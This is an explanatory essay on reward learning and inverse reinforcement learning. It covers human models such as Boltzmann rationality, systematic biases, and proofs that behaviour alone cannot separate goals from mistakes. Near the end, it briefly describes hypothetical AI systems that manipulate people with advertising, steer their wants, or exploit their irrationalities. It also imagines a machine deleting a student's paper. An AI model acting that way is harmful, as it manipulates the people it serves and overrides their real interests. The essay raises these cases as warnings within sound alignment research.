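# Modelling human suboptimality in reward learning, and the problem of checking the models

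## Inferring goals from behaviour

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they do, such as the routes they drive, the demonstrations they give a robot, or the option they pick when asked to compare two. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how much an agent wants it. A computer can then search for behaviour that scores well on this function. When the evidence is observed sequences of actions, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists have worked on the same task since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together.

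Methods for inferring goals from behaviour exist because most goals are hard to write down. Chess is an exception, and *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives its whole reward function as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. Nobody has such a simple function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Inferring the reward can work well where people are reasonably good at the task. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

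But people make some mistakes repeatedly. Someone who always underestimates the drive to work can have the same record of late arrivals as someone who doesn't mind being late. Inferring a person's goals from that record therefore requires a theory of how goals lead to behaviour, including mistakes. What evidence could show that such a theory is right, and what happens to the inferred goal if it is wrong?

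### A walk to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of Alice, who walks through a small grid of streets to find something to eat. A simplified version with invented numbers has all the parts that reward learning needs.

The state is the corner where Alice stands, and each action is a step in some direction. The dynamics determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, after she acts. Here every step succeeds, but a robot's wheels might slip. Her reward function gives 10 for reaching the vegetarian cafe, 7 for reaching the donut shop and 0 elsewhere. The donut shop is one step away, and the cafe is two steps beyond it on the same street.

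Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. From where Alice stands, the donut is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.30 and the cafe is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so she does best to walk past the donuts. A policy is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, at every corner. The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discounting together make up a Markov decision process.

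Ordinary planning works out a good policy from the reward function, whereas IRL works back to the reward from the policy, or a sample of it. Suppose an observer sees Alice turn in at the donut shop. She may like donuts more than the observer thought, or she may have the rewards above but be less patient. With a discount factor of 0.8, the donut is worth 5.60 and the cafe only 5.12. She may also wrongly believe that the cafe is closed, or she may have had a lapse.

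To choose among these explanations, the observer has to assume a human model, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of a theoretical paper, treats the rule as a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The observer looks for a reward function that the human model would turn into the observed policy. A human model and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a decomposition of it. The assumed model is misspecified if it differs from how the person really behaves given their reward.

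### Boltzmann rationality

The most common human model is Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the discounted rewards that follow, and the sum runs over every action b available to the person. The number β sets how strongly the person's choices depend on these values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always taking the best action. With two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their values. Van Roy describes this two-option form as a common way to learn a reward function from people's choices between two stretches of behaviour.

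Take two candidate reward functions for Alice. A cafe-lover has the rewards above, so the cafe beats the donut by 7.29 − 6.30 = 0.99. A donut-lover gives the donut 9.2 instead of 7, which makes it worth 8.28, so the donut wins by 0.99. With β = 1, the cafe-lover goes to the cafe with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.99)) = 0.73 and to the donut shop with probability 0.27. These probabilities are reversed for the donut-lover. If an observer starts at even odds and sees Alice eat one donut, the odds that she is a donut-lover are multiplied by 0.73 / 0.27, about 2.7, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.73. A later visit to the cafe would return the odds to even.

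Noise of this kind can explain lapses. If Alice loves the cafe but eats donuts on three days out of ten, the observer still correctly favours the hypothesis that she loves the cafe, at odds of about 52 to 1. More days would make the observer more certain. But for any positive β, the formula cannot describe a person who picks the worse option more often than the better one.

A systematic bias, a mistake that repeats in one direction and does not average out with more data, can produce such a person. The standard example is hyperbolic discounting. The person divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the effect, instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor at each step. Suppose k = 1 and Alice is ten steps from the donut shop. The donut is worth 7/11 = 0.64 and the cafe 10/13 = 0.77, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth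 7 and the cafe, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in. With the fixed factor of 0.9, this reversal never happens, because the two extra steps to the cafe reduce its value by the same proportion at any distance.

Suppose this Alice eats donuts on seven days out of ten. The calculation that worked before now gives odds of 52 to 1 that she is a donut-lover. After seventy days out of a hundred, the odds exceed 10^17 to 1. With a lower β, the observer reaches the same conclusion more slowly. A related general proof in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong guess about the expert's randomness is equivalent to rescaling the reward, but if the expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting error.

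Evans and colleagues showed that a different human model can reverse the conclusion. They gave their program three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe, and allowed for the possibility of hyperbolic discounting. The program put a probability of 0.59 on a preference for the cafe. Without hyperbolic discounting it inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. (0.59 is hardly a confident verdict, but then three walks are not much evidence.)

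Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the problem to the assumption that a person's choices are independent of one another. In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days running. An observer who uses Boltzmann rationality, and who is certain that the commuter only wants a short walk, still predicts route B for day five as confidently as on day one, because the model treats each day's choice as independent. Real people are consistent, out of habit, muscle memory or a persistent bias. An observer who can revise the reward would naturally conclude that the commuter likes route A. Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning human biases, described the alternative in an interview with Filan (2020) as believing that the person flips a coin in this situation every time and that it always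 comes up tails.

Researchers keep using the formula because it is easy to compute and gives every action some probability, with better actions getting more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list more principled defences, among them a derivation in which a decision-maker has to spend energy to find out which choice is best, but they doubt that the formula covers the ways people really fall short. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action to follow the formula exactly, an odd requirement for someone with limited powers of thought. Anca Dragan, who has used the model in robotics for years, said in her 2023 talk *Optimized Misalignment* that it "can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong".

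The noise in the formula also need not represent mistakes. Economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that a person always chooses optimally but has passing private reasons that the observer cannot see. On that reading, when Alice occasionally chooses a donut, she wants one that day. Researchers working on language models, by contrast, usually treat β as a measure of how noisy human feedback is, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises the fixed β for treating every departure from the reward as uniform noise. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so a good fit to people's choices cannot show which is correct.

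### The student who missed the deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example in which the choice of human model changes what we infer the person wants. A graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline after some late nights.

Under noisy rationality, one missed deadline could be bad luck. If a student keeps missing deadlines, the observer has to find a reward function that makes this roughly sensible behaviour, and so infers that the student prefers to lose sleep in pursuit of a deadline and then miss it. The model also assumes that errors have no consistent direction, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, the observer cannot tell a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and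 wanted to finish even later.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses when they would submit. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the students whose completion was recorded took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their best guess. Even when the students assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days. The best guesses and the actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. The error was closer to a shift in one direction than to random scatter, so an observer who knows about it can correct for it and infer that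 a late student wanted to submit on time but misjudged the work.

The wider evidence on which way to correct is less clear than the thesis study's. *Self-regulation of time*, a later paper on students' time estimates, reports that researchers disagree on whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate how long tasks take. An observer who applied the planning fallacy to a student who habitually overestimates would correct in the wrong direction.

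If the machine assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which the student weighs immediate rewards heavily, it may instead infer that the late nights the student chose were rewarding in themselves. Shah and colleagues imagine such a machine deleting the half-written paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Hyperbolic discounting was the right correction for Alice but is the wrong one for the student, so the observer has to know that a bias is at work in the particular case, not just that people in general have it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also worry that any catalogue of biases reflects what psychologists happen to know at the time and may omit something important. Shah concedes this in an introductory note to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, though he expects even an incomplete list to do better than assuming that people are optimal. The alternative is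 to learn the biases from data along with the rewards, which Shah and colleagues tried, with mixed results.

### The easy goal inference problem

Even complete data about a person's behaviour may not be enough to infer what they want. In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he calls the easy goal inference problem, in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought this problem was wide open.

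The table for Alice would cover every corner and every distance from the donut shop, and what she would do if the shop were shut or if she had eaten there the day before. Even with no uncertainty left about her behaviour, we could not tell from the table whether setting out for the cafe or stopping for a donut was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann later formalised this difficulty as a theorem.

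The table would also contain her answers to questions, including what she says she wants. A commenter on Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed learning first how people want their lives to go, then working out the rest from there. Shah replied that this is also a human model, which assumes that people may be mistaken in everything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought it better than most such models. The commenter conceded that the assumption was a stretch, since they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

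Christiano thought that progress in cognitive science might answer the question, but that it was much more likely to show the question was badly defined. In that case, there would be no single set of wants behind the table to find.

### Why copying is not enough

A machine could avoid inferring a person's goals by predicting what the person would do and doing that. This approach, called imitation learning, does not require identifying which actions were mistakes. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), it works well when data is abundant and new situations resemble the old ones, as in highway driving.

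A machine that imitates a person perfectly also repeats the person's mistakes. A perfect imitation of Alice fetches donuts, and a perfect imitation of the student hands the paper in late. If the machine is meant to do better than the person, it needs a way to distinguish the parts of the behaviour to keep from the parts to drop. In reward learning, the human model provides this. Christiano concludes that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". The usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, doesn't help here, because perfect accuracy leads only to perfect mimicry.

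How much this matters depends on the task. Christiano allows that in narrow domains people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is about right, so the approach can work for a task like driving from one point to another. But when the task is designing a city or running a company, we hope a machine will choose better than the experts it learned from, and the experts' record doesn't show where they went wrong.

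### What it means to check a human model

When researchers say that they have checked a human model, they may mean that it predicts behaviour. They fit it to some of a person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. This test doesn't require knowing what the person wants, so a model can pass it and still get those wants wrong. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what this person values. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about machine learning in general, which is good at predicting observed variables but less useful for inferring variables that nobody observes. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. If the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, the model fits any behaviour perfectly. Suppose Alice eats donuts on 70 per cent of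 days and goes to the cafe on the rest. The donut gets a reward of −0.36 and the cafe −1.20, and the formula with β = 1 returns 70 per cent, but the observer has learned only how often she chooses each lunch.

A more demanding check is whether the method recovers a goal known in advance. Researchers can write a program with a chosen reward function and a chosen bias, let it act, and see whether the inference finds that reward. They can also study people playing a game, such as chess, whose rules define winning. Both approaches provide a ground truth, an independent record of what the agent wanted. Researchers can then score the inference by its regret, which is the reward lost by following the policy it recommends instead of the best one. However, success in these tests may not carry over to ordinary life, because a program has only the biases that somebody thought to give it, and people's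 goals are rarely as clear as they are in chess.

Researchers can also check a model against considered judgement. They can ask Alice whether stopping for the donut was a mistake, once she has had time to reflect away from the temptation, or they can ask impartial observers to judge her walk, as Evans and colleagues did. Unlike forecasts of her behaviour, these judgements are about what Alice wants, and researchers can collect them even though nobody has set her goal. But they rely on a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a want or a mistake that observing behaviour cannot supply. For example, Alice prefers the cafe when she is ten steps from the donut shop but prefers the donut when she reaches the door, so calling the donut a mistake assumes that the preference she had from further away is the one that counts.

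## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Christiano suspected that even a complete table of a person's behaviour would not determine what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer knows the environment and, as in Christiano's problem, the person's full policy, so watching longer would add nothing. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function and a planner, their term for the human model.

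The setting assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. The second assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a situation can include the person's whole history. The setting places no restriction on the human model.

### Every reward function fits

Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some human model turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a human model that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given. The second half of the theorem is that if a human model can produce a policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those human models that could never produce the behaviour.

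Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. The human model in it describes someone whose wants have no effect on what they do, and nobody believes that people are like this. But to exclude such a person, the observer needs a premise about how wants and behaviour are connected. The same gap appears in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy π is for someone with reward function R, the observer has to average over human models p:

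P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The last term is the plausibility of each human model before anyone looks at the behaviour, so the behaviour cannot supply it.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a similar proof for noisy choices between two options. In its model, the log-odds of choosing an option equal the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default, which is a pull towards one option regardless of reward. Suppose someone picks cake over salad 73 per cent of the time (log-odds of about 1). If their attention is 1, they may want cake more by 1 unit and have no default, or they may want salad more by 2 units and have a default of 3 towards cake. For any rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the percentages exactly, so observing more choices of the same kind doesn't help. If the observer assumes that all defaults are zero, they can conclude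 that cake has the higher reward, but not by how much.

### Cake or salad

Suppose a person always chooses cake over salad at lunch. A machine will serve the lunch from now on, and it should serve what the person wants. The table gives three decompositions of the person's policy and the regret of two ways of serving lunch.

| The person wants | Reward of cake | Reward of salad | Human model | Regret of always serving cake | Regret of a coin flip |
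| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | 1 | −1 | Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Salad | −1 | 1 | Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Habit: takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

All three fit the person's behaviour perfectly, however many lunches we observe. If the second is right, a machine that always serves cake gives the person −1 when salad would have given them 1, a regret of 2, which is the largest possible with these limits on reward. Always serving salad has the same worst case, since the person may prefer cake. Choosing by coin flip gives either kind of person an average of 0 when they could have had 1, so its regret is 1 for both. If the machine serves cake with probability q, its worst-case regret is the larger of 2q and 2(1 − q), which is smallest when q = 1/2, as with the coin flip.

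The coin's worst-case regret is half the largest possible regret, and in general no machine can guarantee less than half. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), whose *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines that may receive a false reading of their reward. The proof pairs a reward function with its negative. The evidence fits both equally well, so the machine behaves the same way in both cases. Let M be the best total available under the original reward function, m the worst, and V the total that the machine gets. Its regret is M − V. Under the negative, the best available total is −m and the machine gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be half of M − m or more. For a reward function that makes M − m as large as possible, M − m is also the largest regret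 that any behaviour could have. In the lunch example, M − m is 2. Always serving cake gives regrets of 0 and 2, and the coin gives 1 and 1.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it would get for baking cakes. They add that this is unsurprising, because a reading that could be wrong in any way has no connection to the truth. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related bound. If the set of possible reward functions is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case.

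A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) saw little novelty in this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, since an arbitrary human model plays the same role as an arbitrary false reading. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity more.

The bound also describes the worst case, which can be far-fetched. An observer who is 99 per cent sure that the person is a cake-lover rather than a salad-lover expects a regret of only 0.02 from always serving cake, compared with 1 from flipping the coin. Almost anyone would serve cake on those odds, but the observer's confidence must come from something other than the lunches.

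### The ordinary ambiguity of IRL

IRL researchers have long known that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the person makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh that divides this ambiguity into two parts. One part comes from adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number, neither of which changes which behaviour is best. This part is harmless, since a cake-lover with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 makes the same choices as one with rewards of 1 and −1.

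The other part comes from seeing the person in only one environment. An observer who has seen only the lunches can't tell whether the cake-lover would cross town for cake, or would prefer soup to both. The observer could answer such questions after seeing the person act optimally under every possible set of dynamics. A similar ambiguity remains when the person is noisily rational. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that such a person's policy depends only on the differences between the values of the actions in each state, so an observer cannot detect a change that raises all of these values equally. Rawat and Rust suggest experiments that change the environment as one way to narrow the possibilities.

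Mistakes create an ambiguity that changing the environment does not remove. Suppose someone moves the cake across town and the person walks there to get it. A rational cake-lover would do that, but so would an anti-rational salad-lover, who always does the worst thing by their own preferences, because the worst outcome for a salad-lover is the best one for a cake-lover. The two behave identically in every environment. Habit can also explain the person's behaviour in each new environment if we assume more habits.

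In the interview with Filan, Shah made the related point that requiring a single human model for all environments does not exclude "produce this policy here and that policy there", which technically counts as one model. To exclude it, an observer must also require the model to be reasonable or simple. Shah compares this to the problem of induction, the question of how we can know that the past is a guide to the future.

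### Occam's razor

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't let an observer separate the person's goals from their mistakes. Scientists usually rely on this preference to choose among the endless hypotheses that fit their data, and "no free lunch" theorems like this one normally stop applying once we add it.

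They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some programming language that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. For a decomposition, the program has to output both the human model and the reward function.

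Now take a person's policy for their whole life. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three decompositions of it that they call degenerate:

- The person wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the human model returns the observed policy whatever the reward function.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. In each situation the action they take has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0, and the human model picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
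- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time. The action they take has a reward of −1 and every other action has 0, and the human model picks the lowest.

The second decomposition sounds sensible for the cake-eater, but not over a whole life. It implies that the graduate student in Shah and colleagues' example, who lost sleep over a paper and then missed the deadline, gets a reward for each hour of lost sleep and another for missing the deadline. If either of the first two decompositions is right, people never make mistakes, and if the third is right, everything they do is a mistake.

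All three degenerate decompositions are nearly as simple as any decomposition of the policy can be. The shortest program that outputs a decomposition will output the policy itself if it also applies the human model to the reward function. A few more instructions convert the policy into a degenerate pair. The first pair is a human model that ignores the reward function and returns the policy, with a reward of zero. The second is a human model that picks the action with the highest reward, with a reward of 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The third adds a minus sign to each part of the second, so the human model picks the action with the lowest reward. The length of these added instructions doesn't depend on how complicated the person is.

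Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if such conversions never add more than c bits. In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest decomposition. For example, if the shortest took a million bits and c were 200, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits.

The same method applies to the decomposition that a sensible judge would endorse, which gets the person's wants and biases right. If we reverse the sign of every reward and change the human model so that it reverses the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by two minus signs. The decomposition with the person's real wants and the one with their exact opposite therefore differ in complexity by at most c bits. A machine that maximised the reversed rewards would do the person as much harm as it could.

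### How complicated is the sensible decomposition?

A degenerate pair within c bits of the shortest decomposition may still not be the shortest. A preference for simplicity will mislead the observer badly only if the sensible decomposition is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state that it is longer as Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally, but they do not prove it. It would be hard to prove, because "sensible" here means in line with human judgements about rationality, and a formal definition of those judgements would probably solve the original problem.

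Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains more information than the degenerate pairs. It has to specify how large a person's mistakes are in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs treat either none or all of the person's actions as mistakes. One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A decomposition has to include the exact strength of this effect for each person and account for a stronger effect on chocolate than on wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is irrational, so choosing a decomposition requires judgements that the policy doesn't settle. They also point out that nobody has found a simple recipe in several thousand years of thinking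 about rationality.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong later condensed the argument to the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does. A follow-up essay, *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, gives a numerical example in which someone bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. They value milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, but they bid €10 more if they hear the number 60 just beforehand and €10 less if they hear 0. They therefore bid €50 or €30 for milk chocolate.

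An unbiased bidder would make the same bids if they got €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number they had just heard. An anchored bidder who prefers dark chocolate would also make those bids if the label "sweet" raised their bid for the milk chocolate by €10 and the label "sour" lowered their bid for the dark by €10. Armstrong lists six such combinations, and picking one of them takes about 2.6 bits of information beyond the bids.

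Letting the bidder choose the number would not rule out the theory that they are unbiased and enjoy matching numbers. Such a bidder should choose 0, which makes a low price satisfying, while an anchored bidder who knows about the bias should choose the price they already meant to bid. If the bidder chooses that price, we can still keep the unbiased theory by supposing that they also enjoy stating their own valuation when invited to. Armstrong argues that this addition looks contrived only because we already assume that people want money, and that they know the number is irrelevant or can correct for it. An AI, Armstrong says, doesn't get these assumptions from observation. The essay also claims that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation.

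That last step does not seem to follow. "Prefers milk chocolate and anchors by €10" may be the shortest description of the bids. If it is, the degenerate pairs have to contain it plus an extra instruction or two, which makes them slightly longer. The same may be true of whole people. Their behaviour is enormously complicated, so its shortest description could be too. If the behaviour comes from something like goals and a fallible planner, that shortest description could be the sensible decomposition, and Conjecture 9 would then be false.

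Physics has degenerate pairs too. We could describe the solar system without separate starting positions, using a single law that the planets move as Newton's laws predict from a specified set of positions. This description is only a few words longer than the normal one, and nobody regards that as a failure of Occam's razor. Either description will do for predicting the planets, just as any decomposition will do for predicting a person. But physicists also ask what would happen if a planet started somewhere else, and to answer that they need the real division between laws and starting conditions, which they seem to have found.

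Under the usual preference for simplicity, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability. If the sensible decomposition is the shortest by three bits, the observer favours it over the runner-up at odds of 8 to 1, and further observation never improves those odds, because every candidate predicts the behaviour equally well. If it is a thousand bits longer than the degenerate pairs, the observer becomes practically certain of a wrong answer. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS had a theorem where a later version has the conjecture. The theorem assumed that the biases remain complex even for someone who knows the policy. The reviewer who had doubted the novelty of the regret bound called this assumption strong and unjustified, but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of it convincing.

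### Other measures of simplicity

Complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes pages, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their claim fails there. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They reply that the conversions in the proof are short in any ordinary language. Picking the best action, for example, takes a loop and a comparison. The designer of the special language would also have to know the sensible decomposition already, so using that language would just give the observer the answer.

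Using a complexity measure that counts running time as well as length does not help to exclude the degenerate pairs. The pair in which people want nothing is already fast. The pair in which people want to do exactly what they do is slow, because finding the best action means running the whole policy once for every available action. But if the human model has access to the reward function's code, it can check for this special form and run the policy just once. Limiting the complexity of only one half of the decomposition does not help either, because the pair in which people want nothing has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two degenerate pairs have very simple human models.

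### People read each other's wants

Most of us can tell that the student wanted to finish on time, and we largely agree about such things, so the task seems possible. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share some normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong compares this way of seeing others to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as an agent with beliefs and goals.

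Perhaps a machine could learn from people how to tell goals from mistakes. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and an algorithm learns from them roughly what a bias is. It can then use everything people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels.

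In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias, so labelled examples of one bias don't help much in identifying the other. An algorithm without prior knowledge of these categories would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour. It could predict that someone would write the paper and still have no basis for deciding whether its claims are true, much as we can predict a dishonest politician's speech without taking it literally. Language models can now discuss biases much as people do, which favours the optimistic scenario, but they learned to do so from text that people had already filled with such labels.

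### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, and scientists can also study brains. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which seeing the mechanism helps. A poker player with a full house calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, having concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If the player were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

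We would still have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" means what it appears to mean, and neurons have no such labels. An earlier essay by Armstrong, *Humans have no values*, describes a device whose complete algorithm we know. It presses button 0 until someone outside presses a button marked X, then presses button 1 until someone presses X again, and so on. We could interpret it as wanting to press button 0, with X as a kind of coercive brain surgery. It might instead want to press button 1, with X releasing it from annoying social obligations. Or X might change which button gives it pleasure. All three interpretations fit the algorithm.

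The second part of *Learning human preferences* makes this point with a diagram of an agent, in which boxes labelled "beliefs" and "preferences" feed into a box that selects actions. The diagram still works if we swap the two labels. A commenter suggested that preferences might be something observers calculate from the whole mechanism rather than a part of it.

Brain data would still be useful, because an observer who could see the mechanism might exclude most of the wrong labellings with a few mild premises. Armstrong suggests premises such as "preferences change more slowly than beliefs", which is much less contentious than a judgement about whether eating a particular donut was a mistake. The observer still needs some premises, but the proof doesn't show that they have to be strong.

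### Is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem. Hume argued that facts about what is never entail, by themselves, a conclusion about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the person's behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends this to every method that learns from records of human choices, rankings or corrections. It argues that more behavioural data cannot help, because what people chose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct.

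The parallel with Hume is loose, though. What Alice wants for lunch seems to be a fact about her, and whether anyone ought to give it to her is a separate question. The proof shows that one set of facts doesn't determine another, and it would hold even if Hume had been wrong. Hume's problem is more relevant when a person has two conflicting wants and the observer has to decide which one is the mistake. Alice prefers the cafe from a distance and the donut at the door, and it is hard to see what additional fact about her would show which preference is the mistake.

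*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that evidence can cross the is-ought gap if we treat the rewards people feel as evidence about their values. Someone who tries escamoles, a dish of insects, and feels disgust has some reason to think they don't value the dish. But they also know they have an automatic aversion to eating insects, so they partly discount the feeling. This is a fair account of how people revise their opinions about what they want. It works because the person already accepts that feelings usually reflect values and that this one may be an exception, but an outside observer would have to assume both.

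### Assuming that people are roughly competent

The simplest response is to assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This assumption excludes the anti-rational eater, who systematically orders the worst lunch, along with the sign-flipped version of every sensible decomposition. Shah and colleagues used a form of it when they started their learned human model from optimal planning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses another form, in which the person starts out badly but learns to do well, and proves that some inferences are then reliable while others remain impossible.

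Armstrong and Mindermann would not object to assuming that people are competent. This is a normative assumption, and they want researchers to look for such assumptions. They claim only that behaviour cannot supply them. But assuming competence excludes only one of the three degenerate pairs. A person who wants to do exactly what they do is perfectly competent, more so than any real human being. Under this pair, the student wanted to miss the deadline. A person who wants nothing is also perfectly competent, since every action is then as good as every other. The more strongly an observer believes in competence, the more probable these two pairs become relative to the sensible decomposition, in which people do make mistakes.

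This could be harmful if the machine can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like them. An observer who assumes that people are always competent has to draw the same conclusion. Even a system that gives this explanation a low probability may get a higher expected reward by steering people towards wants that are very easy to satisfy. A system that correctly separates wants from mistakes poses a different risk. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI that has learned people's irrationalities can use them to exploit people.

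The observer therefore also needs to know where people make mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning this from tasks in which researchers already know the person's goal.

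## Proofs about what extra information separates goals from mistakes

Economists studied an easier version of this problem in the 1990s. They assumed that people choose well given what they know, apart from some noise, so they didn't have to separate mistakes from goals. They still found that choices alone don't determine rewards, and they proved which further assumptions would be enough to determine them. Computer scientists have since proved similar results, some of which allow for people who make mistakes.

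Economists want to know rewards so that they can predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world. It has hardly varied, so past behaviour can't directly show what a cut would do. Researchers estimated what Danish drivers want, simulated a cut, and found that combining a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most people better off. Such a prediction depends on having the right rewards, which a good fit to existing behaviour doesn't guarantee.

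### What choices reveal about rewards

Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between two action values:

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The observer can't see how an action value divides between the immediate reward and the rewards that follow.

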